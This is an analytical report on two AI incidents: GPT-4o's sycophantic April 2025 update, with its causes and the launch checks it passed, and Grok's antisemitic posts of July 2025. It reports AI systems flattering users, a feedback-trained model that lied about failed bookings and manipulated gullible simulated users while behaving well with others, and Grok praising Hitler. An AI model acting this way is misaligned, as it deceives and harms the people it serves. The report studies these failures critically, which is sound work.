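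An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the model can answer honestly or with flattery. The main signal gives the honest answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6. User feedback gives the honest answer 0.3 and the flattering one 0.9. If feedback carries a share $w$ of the total weight, the two answers score

$$\text{honest: } 0.8(1-w)+0.3w \qquad \text{flattering: } 0.6(1-w)+0.9w$$

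The flattering answer scores higher once $w$ is above 25%. At 20%, the honest answer still leads by 0.70 to 0.66, but at 30% it trails by 0.65 to 0.69. This can happen without anyone deciding that the model should flatter people, and even though the honest answer always scores higher on the main signal.

Two changes can each pass a test alone but fail together, as the same numbers show. Suppose the developer raises the weight on feedback from 10% to 20%. Separately, staff change the training data so that the model writes more polished flattery, which increases its score on the main signal from 0.6 to 0.7.

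| Version of the model | Honest answer | Flattering answer | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 0.75 | 0.63 | Honesty |
| More weight on feedback | 0.70 | 0.66 | Honesty |
| More polished flattery | 0.75 | 0.72 | Honesty |
| Both changes | 0.70 | 0.74 | Flattery |

OpenAI tests adjustments separately, then combines them into one model. It evaluates the combined model before launch, but only an evaluation that tests for flattery would detect the result in the last row. The example is much simpler than real training, which shifts the model a little each round instead of choosing a winner once. Crossing the threshold therefore starts a gradual shift toward flattery, which further training reinforces.

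Employees' accounts differ slightly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams reviewed the update afterwards and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, wrote on Reddit that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used the feedback. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, said on X that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. If he was right, the system prompt was a second cause. OpenAI replaced the prompt and then the model within about two days, so users' experience of the repair doesn't show how much each contributed. The company has since written that system prompts affect a model's answers less than post-training does, which suggests that the reward signals mattered more.

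This explanation is OpenAI's own. Retraining the update without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal would test it directly, but the post-mortem doesn't describe such a run.

The thumbs signal can't fully explain the sycophancy, because it was new in April and the version from late March, known inside OpenAI as GG, was already sycophantic. Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, which according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries included GG. Something else must already have been making GPT-4o sycophantic, and the April changes made it much worse. OpenAI's statement that the April update made the model "noticeably more sycophantic" is consistent with this. The rollback therefore returned hundreds of millions of people to a version that Altman had described as a milder case of the same fault. OpenAI didn't go back further because it did not want to lose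 GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

### Do people reward flattery?

OpenAI's explanation depends on users preferring answers that agree with them. Researchers had studied this preference for years before the update, and the evidence is more complicated than the usual summary that people like flattery and so models learn it.

In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra suggested that training on human approval could produce models that please their judges with flawed answers. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues showed that models tended to give answers that matched users' stated views. Sharma, Tong and colleagues then tested five assistants, two of them OpenAI's, on more realistic tasks in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). The assistants commented more warmly on the same poem or argument when the researchers added a line such as "I really like the poem". When the researchers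 answered correct replies with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3, an Anthropic model, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

To look for the cause, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer a person preferred. But no single feature changed the probability of preference by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also tended to prefer truthful answers. When the team optimised answers against the preference model used to train Claude 2, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

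Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested something much closer to what OpenAI would do five months later. They trained a small open model with ordinary safety training over several rounds, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other models playing users. Within a few rounds, it encouraged simulated users to go back to drugs and agreed with extreme political views. In a booking task, it claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, because users marked it down for mentioning errors. When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them and behaved properly with everyone else. The users were all simulated, some of them designed to be gullible, and their feedback was the only reward, whereas OpenAI combined user feedback with other rewards. The experiment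 shows that training on user feedback can produce this behaviour, but not how strong the effect was in GPT-4o.

Other results point the other way. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) found that training against one publicly available reward model only slightly increased a model's flattery of users' poems. The most thorough check is *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, an OpenAI competitor. It argues that earlier work often counted all agreement as sycophancy, although agreeing with a user who is right is good service. The study labelled users' claims as valid or not and examined three sets of human judgments. For each set, it subtracted the share of comparisons in which people preferred the less agreeable answer from the share in which they preferred the more agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points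 in Anthropic's data from paid workers, 8.6 on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two answers, and 1.5 in a set that samples people from five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three sets, and the preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right.

That weakens the simple story about flattery, but thumbs-up ratings could still have contributed to the problem. The gap depended heavily on who was judging. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the more agreeable answer had an advantage of 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena and 3.4 points among Anthropic's workers, and a slight disadvantage in the five-country set. Arena voters are probably the best guide of the three groups to the feedback OpenAI was adding to its training because, like ChatGPT users, they are members of the public judging replies to their own messages.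 However, they choose between two answers rather than rating one.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that, across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. OpenAI's update included changes to memory, and the company said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. A profile in an experiment isn't the same as ChatGPT's memory, but memory may have contributed more to the sycophancy than OpenAI suggested in its post-mortem.

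### What each check could see

OpenAI had several checks between training and release, and the update got through all of them.

OpenAI first ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions on maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The update did well, including on most tests of behaviour, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not connected that work to the release process.

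The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users, such as someone seeking help with a weapon. OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions about suicide and health. It measured other problems with the model's own behavior, such as deception, mainly to track progress over time. None of these categories covered a chatbot that praises a sincere user's foolish plan.

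OpenAI then compared the candidates in small-scale A/B tests with users, looking at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the rate at which users returned had become an important measure for the ChatGPT product team.

Finally, staff talked with the model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", and some testers felt that it was slightly off. OpenAI says that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in this testing because some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. In the *Times* account, which is more damaging, a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, says the team said that HH felt off. The reporters describe the model as too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users with over-the-top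 language. Three employees said that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

Both accounts could be literally true. Staff may have discussed flattery among themselves while the formal test report mentioned only tone, since excessive praise is a matter of tone. The article places the Slack channel before the launch decision but gives no date for it, and the public evidence doesn't show whether the people who made that decision had read the channel. If they had, the company's phrase "wasn't explicitly flagged" would be misleading. If they hadn't, the company had a specific warning and no reliable way of getting it to the people who needed it.

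The decision to launch is clearer. OpenAI says that it weighed positive evaluations and A/B results against "the subjective flags of the expert testers", and launched because the users who had tried the model liked it. But if people reward flattery, a model trained partly on their approval will do well in a test of their approval by flattering them. A good A/B result was therefore likely whether the update was excellent or sycophantic. The offline evaluations didn't measure flattery either. Only the testers were judging the model's manner by something other than whether users enjoyed it, so their opinion deserved much more weight than it got.

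*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), which analyses online discussions, found that many users believed the flattery was a deliberate business decision to keep people using the product. No public evidence shows that anyone at OpenAI asked for a flattering model, and the company withdrew the update within days. But the suspicion has some basis. OpenAI was measuring whether people came back, flattery apparently brought them back, and the company chose the candidate model that did best. That process can produce a flattering product without anyone intending it.

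### What OpenAI knew

OpenAI's own rules already prohibited this behaviour. The version of its *Model Spec* (2025) dated two weeks before the launch has a section headed "Don't be sycophantic", which says the assistant should be a "firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise". The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode* had quoted this wording before GPT-4.5 was released. In one of the section's examples, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku with the wrong number of syllables, and the Spec marks an answer as a violation because it praises the poem without mentioning the error. Staff could have turned such examples into a small test. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' published rules, uses the April update as an example of the gap between those rules and models' behaviour.

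Tests for sycophancy also existed outside OpenAI. Anthropic had developed an evaluation in 2022, and Sharma and colleagues had published their questions and code in 2023. *Introducing the Glazing Score* (Thacker, 2025) describes a rough public benchmark that a security researcher and a friend had built by April 30, five days after the launch, and named after the slang word for excessive praise.

There were also signs from users. In March, Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, later said this "got it on our radar". In the same month, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published research that included a month-long study of 981 people, in which the heaviest users had the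 worst mental and social outcomes on average. That doesn't show that ChatGPT harmed them, since lonely or troubled people may use it more. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that safety researchers suggested nudging people to take breaks during very long sessions. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed, and the company shelved the idea for months.

The research papers warned about models in general, and the emails described strange conversations without identifying a cause. The testers commented on this particular model in the days before its release. Their remarks and OpenAI's earlier discussions of the risk made this kind of failure foreseeable.

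It is less certain that an off-the-shelf test would have caught the update. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the company "definitely should have had tests for sycophancy", and then asked what they would have shown. His question is fair, because Williams and colleagues found that their manipulative models often scored no worse than before on existing sycophancy tests. But those models had learned to hide their behaviour from most users, whereas HH flattered almost everyone and users noticed at once. A crude test would probably have caught it.

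### The hindsight objection

People who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Testers often find something odd about a new model, and if OpenAI had stopped every time one of them felt uneasy, it might never have released anything. Concerns that came to nothing rarely get press coverage.

How much a vague complaint should count depends on how often testers complain and how often launches go wrong. OpenAI has published neither figure, so take an invented case. Testers call one launch in three "off", one launch in twenty is bad, and every bad launch is among those they flag. Then in 60 launches there are 20 flags and 3 bad launches, and the chance that a flagged launch is bad is

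$$P(\text{bad}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{P(\text{flag}\mid\text{bad})\,P(\text{bad})}{P(\text{flag})}=\frac{1\times 0.05}{0.33}\approx 0.15$$

So 17 of the 20 flagged launches would have been fine. A manager who overruled the testers would usually have been right, and would have had a good record until April 2025. Assuming that testers catch every bad launch is also generous. If they caught only half, the figure would be 7.5%.

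This is a good reply to the claim that the testers' unease proved the model was faulty, but it doesn't show that the launch was reasonable. A 15% risk can justify a precaution without justifying a cancellation. Cancelling 20 updates to avoid 3 bad ones would also lose the other 17. A smaller step that reliably prevents the harm is worth taking if its drawbacks amount to less than about 15% of the damage a bad launch would do. OpenAI put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, some of them ill or in distress, so the possible damage was large. It also expected the change to be "fairly subtle", and for that reason didn't announce it in advance, so a short delay would have done little harm.

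OpenAI could have taken ordinary precautions, such as asking the uneasy testers what bothered them and having people score a few hundred of HH's answers for unearned praise. It could also have kept the update with a small share of users for another week and, with their permission, read their conversations instead of counting their ratings. The post-mortem describes the choice as whether to "withhold deploying this update", which leaves out the steps between a full launch and none. One of the company's later promises, an optional "alpha" phase in which volunteers try some updates first, is such a step.

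The content of the warning also matters, which is why the Slack channel is important. Suppose testers complain specifically about excessive flattery before only one launch in ten, and every bad launch is still among them. After such a complaint, the chance of trouble is 50%, and launching without further checks would be hard to defend. If the decision-makers heard only that the model seemed "slightly off", they should have looked harder before launching, but if they heard that "it flatters people", they overruled a correct diagnosis of something their own rules prohibited.

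Either way, the failure counts as an unintended effect of a change. OpenAI controlled every layer involved, including the reward signals, the tests and the launch date, and nobody outside attacked the model. Its best defence is that it acted within three days, admitted that it had overruled its testers, and gave outsiders most of the information they needed to criticise it.

### After the rollback

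OpenAI promised to treat faults of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgment and the A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process and announce small updates. Georgetown Law pointed out in July 2025 that the company had published only summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone outside to verify them. That summer, under an agreement between the two companies, Anthropic tested OpenAI's public models for sycophancy and other traits (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*). Such tests can measure how a finished model behaves, but they can't confirm what OpenAI changed in its training or approval process.

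The first published sycophancy figures appeared in August in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the new model's safety. On an offline sycophancy test, where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052. In early A/B tests on real traffic, GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers 69% less often to free users and 75% less often to paying users. Because the comparison was with the most recent GPT-4o rather than the April version, the improvement goes beyond reversing the April update.

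The offline figure may overstate the improvement. OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used that score as a reward signal in training. If the offline test uses the same kind of score, part of the gain may come from the model learning to satisfy that grader, much as GPT-4o had learned to earn thumbs-up ratings from users. The figures from real traffic are better evidence, though OpenAI produced those too. Some outside support came in October, when psychiatrists at Stanford working with the non-profit Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but still poor at noticing harmful patterns over a long conversation. That month OpenAI also updated ChatGPT with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), the update reduced unsatisfactory answers to people in distress by 65–80%.

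Reducing sycophancy may also make a model less responsive to good new information. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compared how readily models give way to users with how readily they change an answer when they receive such information. Models that did less of one tended to do less of the other, so a model that scores well on a sycophancy test may just be stubborn. A developer that measures only flattery could replace one fault with another without noticing, as OpenAI had done by measuring only approval.

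The other drawback was commercial. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many people missed the old model and found the new one cold, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) records that OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. Also in August 2025, the parents of a teenager who had taken his own life sued OpenAI. Two months later, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of how chatbots respond to delusional users, quotes Altman's promise that October of a personality "that behaves more like what people liked about 4o" for those who wanted it.

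A chatbot can be warm without flattering people, and adults may reasonably choose a friendlier one. But after the update, OpenAI knew that how much people liked a model was a poor guide to whether it was good for them. It had tests for the difference and had promised in writing to block launches that failed them. If a later version flatters its users because the company wanted them to come back more often, OpenAI will have permitted that behaviour.

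## Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025

Nobody at Microsoft had asked for a hostile chatbot, and nobody at OpenAI had asked for a fawning one. Grok's case is harder to classify because people at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did write instructions that pushed the chatbot in a political direction. xAI disowned some of these instructions after users noticed the results, and kept others.

xAI runs a version of Grok inside X, which Musk merged with the company in March 2025. When a user tags @grok in a post, the bot replies in public, often in fewer than 450 characters. When it goes wrong, everyone can see it, and trolls can join in.

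### February and May

In February 2025, Grok's prompt included an instruction that shielded Musk and Donald Trump from accusations of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, blamed it on a former OpenAI employee who hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". According to Fortune (2025), he added that "Elon was not involved at any point" and that the system was "working as it should", because anyone could read the prompt and xAI had removed the line once people complained.

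Babuschkin also said, in a post that has since disappeared, that the employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* preserves the post. Babuschkin meant this as a defence of xAI, but he was also admitting that one employee could change Grok's instructions for everybody without review. The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* reports that two days earlier xAI had patched Grok to stop it writing that Musk and Trump deserved the death penalty. That patch is easy to defend, but it shows that staff were already using the prompt to deal with embarrassing answers about the company's owner.

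Grok's "white genocide" replies lasted for several hours on May 14. xAI ignored reporters for more than a day before it blamed an unauthorised edit to the prompt, made at about 3:15 a.m. on May 14. It did not name the person responsible. Musk often makes similar claims about South Africa, and the time of the edit led many people to suspect him, but nobody has produced evidence that he made it.

The cause of the May replies is better established than that of anything Grok did in July. In 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?*, Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, gave two reasons for suspecting the prompt. Adjusting the model itself would have taken longer, and it would have changed only the answers to relevant questions, whereas text placed in front of every message could also affect answers about baseball statistics. Mark Riedl of Georgia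 Tech also pointed to the prompt, though he thought botched post-training was possible. Informed Comment (2025) reports that researchers then got similar replies by putting an instruction to treat the "white genocide" claims as true in front of ordinary questions. Their experiment shows that such a prompt is enough to produce the behaviour and, together with xAI's own admission, leaves little doubt about the cause, even though xAI never published the altered text.

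xAI then made promises, which Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* lists. Besides tightening its review of prompt edits, which someone had "circumvented", it would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and hire a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

### The July sequence

In June Grok told a user that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadlier than left-wing violence since 2016. Several studies support the claim about deadliness. Musk accused the bot of "parroting legacy media" and said xAI would rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" and retrain Grok on the result. He asked users for politically incorrect facts to use in training. Czopek reports that users' suggestions included claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that Michelle Obama is a man.

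| Date in 2025 (Pacific time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Friday, July 4 | Musk announces that xAI has "improved @Grok significantly" |
| Saturday, July 5 | Grok repeats an antisemitic stereotype about Jewish executives in Hollywood |
| Sunday, July 6, 4:01 p.m. | xAI publishes new prompt lines, one of them about "politically incorrect" claims |
| Monday, July 7, about 11 p.m. | xAI updates code that feeds text to the bot |
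| Tuesday, July 8 | Grok praises Hitler. xAI disables the bot at 3:13 p.m. and removes the "politically incorrect" line |
| Wednesday, July 9 | Musk says Grok was "too compliant to user prompts". xAI launches Grok 4, a new model |
| Friday, July 11, late evening | xAI apologises and publishes its explanation |
| Tuesday, July 15 | xAI changes Grok 4's prompt to fix two further problems |

The worst thread on July 8 involved an X account that had a Jewish surname and had mocked children killed in floods at a Texas summer camp. Grok used the wording of an antisemitic meme to claim that the surname fitted a pattern among left-wing activists. When a user asked which twentieth-century figure could best deal with the problem, it named Hitler. When another user asked why, it described the methods of the Holocaust and called them effective.

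Grok also called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character, and wrote graphic sexual threats against a user. It claimed to have identified the woman behind the account in a video, but NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) found that the video had apparently been online since 2021, so the accusation was probably false as well as antisemitic. Turkey blocked some access to the bot, and Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission.

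Four explanations have circulated for these posts: the line xAI published on July 6, old instructions that xAI later blamed, a change in training, and provocation by users. All four can be partly true.

### The published line

A new line in Grok's system prompt said that its response "should not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. Another line told it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. Confirming that the first line caused the posts would require running the July 8 version of Grok on the same threads many times, with and without that line.

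The evidence is mostly about timing. xAI added the line to Grok's prompt on Sunday, the posts appeared on Tuesday, and xAI removed the line the same day. In *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a non-profit that explains AI's dangers, said the prompt change caused Grok's move to the right.

But Grok wrote its replies about Hollywood on Saturday, a day before the line appeared in the public copy, according to Fast Company (2025). xAI may already have been using the line, since staff updated that copy by hand. If it wasn't, something else had changed, because Grok had called claims of Jewish control antisemitic as recently as June, according to eWeek.

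The line had been public for 31 hours when xAI updated its code on Monday night. In that time, users complained that Grok was calling the election of more Democrats "detrimental" and citing the conservative Heritage Foundation. xAI seems to have wanted that political tilt. The known posts praising Hitler date from Tuesday. If the line alone were enough to produce them, some should have appeared earlier, although trolls may not yet have noticed what they could get the bot to write. xAI evidently didn't think the line was to blame, because it restored the line within about a week, adding that claims needed "empirical evidence".

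### Two experiments with published prompts

The *New York Times* tested how much the published prompts mattered. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, and put them to Grok through its API, the interface through which outside programs use a model. The API let them choose the system prompt, so they ran the questions with the prompts xAI had used on different dates and compared the answers.

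When the reporters asked which political side had been more violent since 2016, Grok with the May 16 prompt declined to answer without "neutral statistics". With the July 6 prompt, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. The July 8 version wrote that there were "potentially infinite" genders, and the July 11 version called that idea "subjective fluff". By July 11, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion (quoted in FlowingData, 2025). A version for businesses that runs without these prompts gave more neutral answers, much like ChatGPT's.

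The reporters varied little besides the prompt, so this is good evidence that xAI's edits changed Grok's political answers. The overall count is weaker evidence. If "more than half" means 21 questions and "about a third" means 14, a fair coin tossed 35 times would give a split at least that uneven, in either direction, about 30% of the time. The division by subject is more convincing than the total, and so are outright reversals like the one on political violence, if they recur when someone asks the question again.

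The *Times* did not reproduce the July posts. It asked Grok survey questions, whereas the bot on X was replying to threads full of trolls. The July 8 version that the *Times* tested also gave a progressive answer about gender, which suggests that it was not in the same state as the bot that was praising Hitler that day.

Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, asked whether an outsider who sees only a chatbot's answers can tell that its owner has changed its instructions. They adapted their four-step method from earlier work on stolen prompts.

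1. Put the same open questions to the chatbot at two different times and collect several answers to each.
2. Convert every answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. Average the embeddings in each batch and measure how closely the two averages agree. Call this similarity $s_{\text{obs}}$.
4. Shuffle the answers to each question between the two batches at random, recompute the similarity, and repeat this $N$ times.

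If nothing has changed, the real batches should look like the shuffled ones. The test therefore counts how often a shuffle makes the batches at least as different as they really were:

$$p=\frac{\text{number of shuffles with } s\le s_{\text{obs}}}{N}$$

When $p$ is below 0.05, it reports a change.

Kröger and Barkett tested Grok 4 with its published prompt and a version they altered to include a conservative Christian worldview. GPT-4o supplied general questions meant to reveal a person's outlook. The test compared two batches of answers at a time, flagging all 37 comparisons in which the prompts differed and none of the 13 in which they were identical. In other trials on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4, it was right at least 95% of the time, even when the altered prompt told the model to let a conspiracy theory guide its answers without mentioning it.

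Thirteen clean results are too few to rule out a true false-alarm rate of up to about 20%. All 37 successes also involved the same altered prompt, which changed Grok's whole worldview and so was probably easy to detect. Kröger and Barkett acknowledge a more basic limit, that the method detects any difference, so even spelling mistakes in a prompt can set it off. Checking Grok every hour at the 0.05 threshold would also produce about one false alarm a day.

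This experiment doesn't reproduce the July posts either, and it wasn't meant to. Such a monitor running on the X bot on the night of July 7 would probably have raised an alarm within hours, but it couldn't have shown whether the cause was a new prompt, a new model or a flood of trolls.

### The instructions xAI blamed

xAI's own explanation concerns different text. In its statement of July 11, the company said that the Monday night update had accidentally added a set of "deprecated", meaning retired, instructions to what the bot received. *Groks instructies*, a page on a Dutch-language site, reproduces the whole statement, and Engadget and Willison quote large parts of it. The retired text described Grok as a "maximally based and truth seeking AI", "based" being slang for unconcerned with liberal opinion. It told Grok to mention any related news, to be "extremely skeptical" and not to defer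 blindly to mainstream authority. It also banned links and citations in replies.

xAI said its ablations had traced the problem to three lines. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and "Reflect that in your response". The third told it to reply "just like a human" and "keep it engaging". According to xAI, these lines made Grok put engaging the user above its other values and reinforce whatever was already in the thread, including hate speech.

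The mechanism is believable because Bing's chatbot had become hostile during long arguments even without an instruction to match the user's tone, and xAI's retired text gave Grok that instruction. The timing also fits the retired text better than the published line, since the posts praising Hitler came within hours of the update.

To confirm xAI's account, outsiders would need the record of the code change and the rate of hateful replies with and without each line. xAI published neither. It said it had run "multiple ablations and experiments" and that simulations of the offending threads gave clean results after the fix, but it didn't say how many answers it tested or how often bad ones appeared. Outsiders could have put the quoted lines into xAI's API, but the test would have been imperfect because the API may not have served exactly the model behind the X bot. The test became harder on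 May 15, 2026, when xAI was due to retire Grok 3 and the original Grok 4 from the API (Willison, 2026).

TechCrunch's *xAI and Grok apologize for ‘horrific behavior’* (2025) reports that the historian Angus Johnston called xAI's account "easily falsified". He pointed out that in one of the most widely shared examples, Grok introduced the antisemitism itself, with no earlier bigoted post in the thread, and persisted while several users objected. This is a strong objection to the idea that Grok was only echoing its surroundings, but a weaker one to the line about causing offence, which doesn't depend on what anyone else has written.

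Willison found that this line does not appear in xAI's published prompt history. The company had been publishing prompts only since May, so the line may be older, which would fit the word "deprecated", or xAI may have been using text it hadn't published. Either way, the public record that xAI promised in May didn't show what the bot was receiving on July 8.

Part of the retired text resembled an earlier instruction. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that about two months before, Grok's prompt already included a warning against deferring to mainstream authority or media. In mid-May, Grok answered a question about the Holocaust by saying it was "skeptical" of the death toll given by "mainstream sources", which is close to the wording of that instruction. xAI attributed the May incident to an unauthorised change, and it did not single out the line about scepticism in its July ablations. But a developer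 that had seen both the earlier instruction and the Holocaust reply should have been wary of such wording.

Even if xAI's account is entirely correct and the instructions came back by accident, someone at the company had originally written them for Grok.

### Provocation

On July 9 Musk wrote that Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated". There is plenty of evidence that users tried to manipulate it. NPR reports that neo-Nazi accounts goaded the bot into recommending a second Holocaust. The Hollywood replies on July 5 came after a user asked whether "a particular group" ran the industry, according to The Algemeiner's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade*.

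Provocation can't explain why the posts came when they did, because X had plenty of trolls in June too. To show that users were the main cause, xAI could have sorted all the hateful replies of July 8 by whether the thread was already antisemitic, then replayed the same threads to the version of the bot from a week earlier. If the earlier bot had answered the same way, Musk would have been right. xAI had the records to do this but published no comparison. Johnston's example suggests that at least some of the posts came in threads that were not already antisemitic.

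Musk also conceded a good deal with this remark, because a bot that anyone on X can summon will meet people who want to embarrass it, as Microsoft learned from Tay in 2016. xAI knew this, since it said its work on the bot included testing it against the range of "personas on X".

### Training

Solomon Messing, a research professor at New York University who used to work at Twitter, thinks a change in training is a more likely cause of the posts than a prompt. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* he says developers normally prevent hateful output during post-training, or with a separate program that detects hate speech. He says relying on one line in a prompt to prevent it in Grok would be "like attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape".

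Messing spoke before xAI published the retired instructions, so he was judging only the "politically incorrect" line. The retired lines, which told Grok to match the tone of a thread and not to worry about offence, push much harder toward offensive posts. His argument therefore weakens the theory that was popular that week more than it weakens xAI's eventual explanation. He also thought that several causes might have combined and that nobody outside xAI had enough information to be sure.

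There are some hints that training was the cause. In its first statement, on July 8, xAI wrote of updating the model "where training could be improved". Musk had asked for politically incorrect training material in June, and nobody has said publicly what the July 4 improvement consisted of. Researchers have found that narrow training can cause broad misbehaviour, so even a small batch of such material might matter. But retraining is slow and expensive, and it's a poor explanation for behaviour that began overnight, unless xAI switched to a different model at the same time.

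In *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, Read reports a theory from Wyatt Walls, who tests language models, that xAI had quietly put Grok 4 on X before its launch. Walls noticed that Grok had answered a question about Jeffrey Epstein as though it were Musk, and Grok 4 was later found to consult Musk's opinions. Read speculates that a chatbot imitating Musk would pick up antisemitism from him. This is interesting but weakly supported, because earlier versions of Grok had also learned from a great deal of writing about Musk.

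Settling the matter would require a record of which model the X bot used each day and a test of that model and its predecessor under the same prompt, but neither is public.

### Was the fault "independent" of the model?

xAI said that the cause was a code update and was "independent of the underlying language model". This could mean that nobody had changed the model, or that the model had nothing to do with the result.

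The claim that nobody had changed the model is plausible. xAI said that no other service using Grok was affected. If that is true, it is good evidence, because a faulty model should have misbehaved in xAI's own app as well as on X. The company also said that deleting the instructions fixed the problem. Outsiders cannot check whether the deletion fixed it, and their only evidence that other services were unaffected is the lack of similar reports from elsewhere.

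The model almost certainly contributed to the posts, despite the claim that it had nothing to do with them. None of the instructions xAI quoted mentions Jews, Hitler or the Holocaust. In Johnston's example the thread didn't supply the bigotry, so it must have come from something the model had learned, or perhaps from something it found while searching. The instructions then led the model to express it. Other developers also tell their chatbots to be engaging and to match a user's tone, and a well-trained model should refuse to praise Hitler even with such instructions.

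Researchers could test xAI's claim by running Grok and another company's model on the same threads, each with and without the three prompt lines. If only Grok with the lines praises Hitler, both the lines and the model are causes. If both models praise Hitler only when given the lines, xAI's claim is well supported.

After the July 8 posts, xAI announced that it had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". An effective filter would have blocked most of those posts, whatever their cause, so xAI either had no such filter at the time or had one that didn't work.

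Within days, xAI blamed the model for another fault, Grok 4's searches for Musk's posts. On July 15 it said the model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions and, knowing that xAI had built it, looked up what the company or Musk had said in order to "align itself with the company". If that explanation is right, the searches were a learned habit. xAI responded by adding an instruction to the prompt that Grok's answers must not come from "any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

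In the other fix that day, xAI told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity. Field's *Grok will no longer call itself Hitler* reports that users who asked the most expensive version of Grok 4 for its surname had been getting the answer "Hitler". The model had no surname, so it searched the web and found the jokes about MechaHitler that followed the July 8 posts. Bing's chatbot had found its own press coverage the same way in 2023.

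### The third time

In July, for the third time in under five months, xAI blamed text in Grok's prompt that it said should not have been there. In *No, Grok, No*, thezvi adapted an old saying, "Three (escalating) times is enemy action," to suggest that the pattern was not a coincidence.

Repetition is good evidence against bad luck. Suppose a careful company lets a harmful prompt change reach the public once every two years on average, and a careless one does so four times a year. If the failures are independent and $\lambda$ is the average number in six months, the chance of three or more in that time is

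$$1-e^{-\lambda}\left(1+\lambda+\frac{\lambda^2}{2}\right)$$

For the careful company, $\lambda$ is 0.25 and the chance of at least three failures is about 0.2%. For the careless one, $\lambda$ is 2 and the chance is about 32%, or roughly 150 times higher. These rates are invented, and Grok also attracts more scrutiny than most chatbots, so people probably catch more of its failures. But even with numbers much less favourable to the carelessness explanation, three failures would still be much more likely at a careless company.

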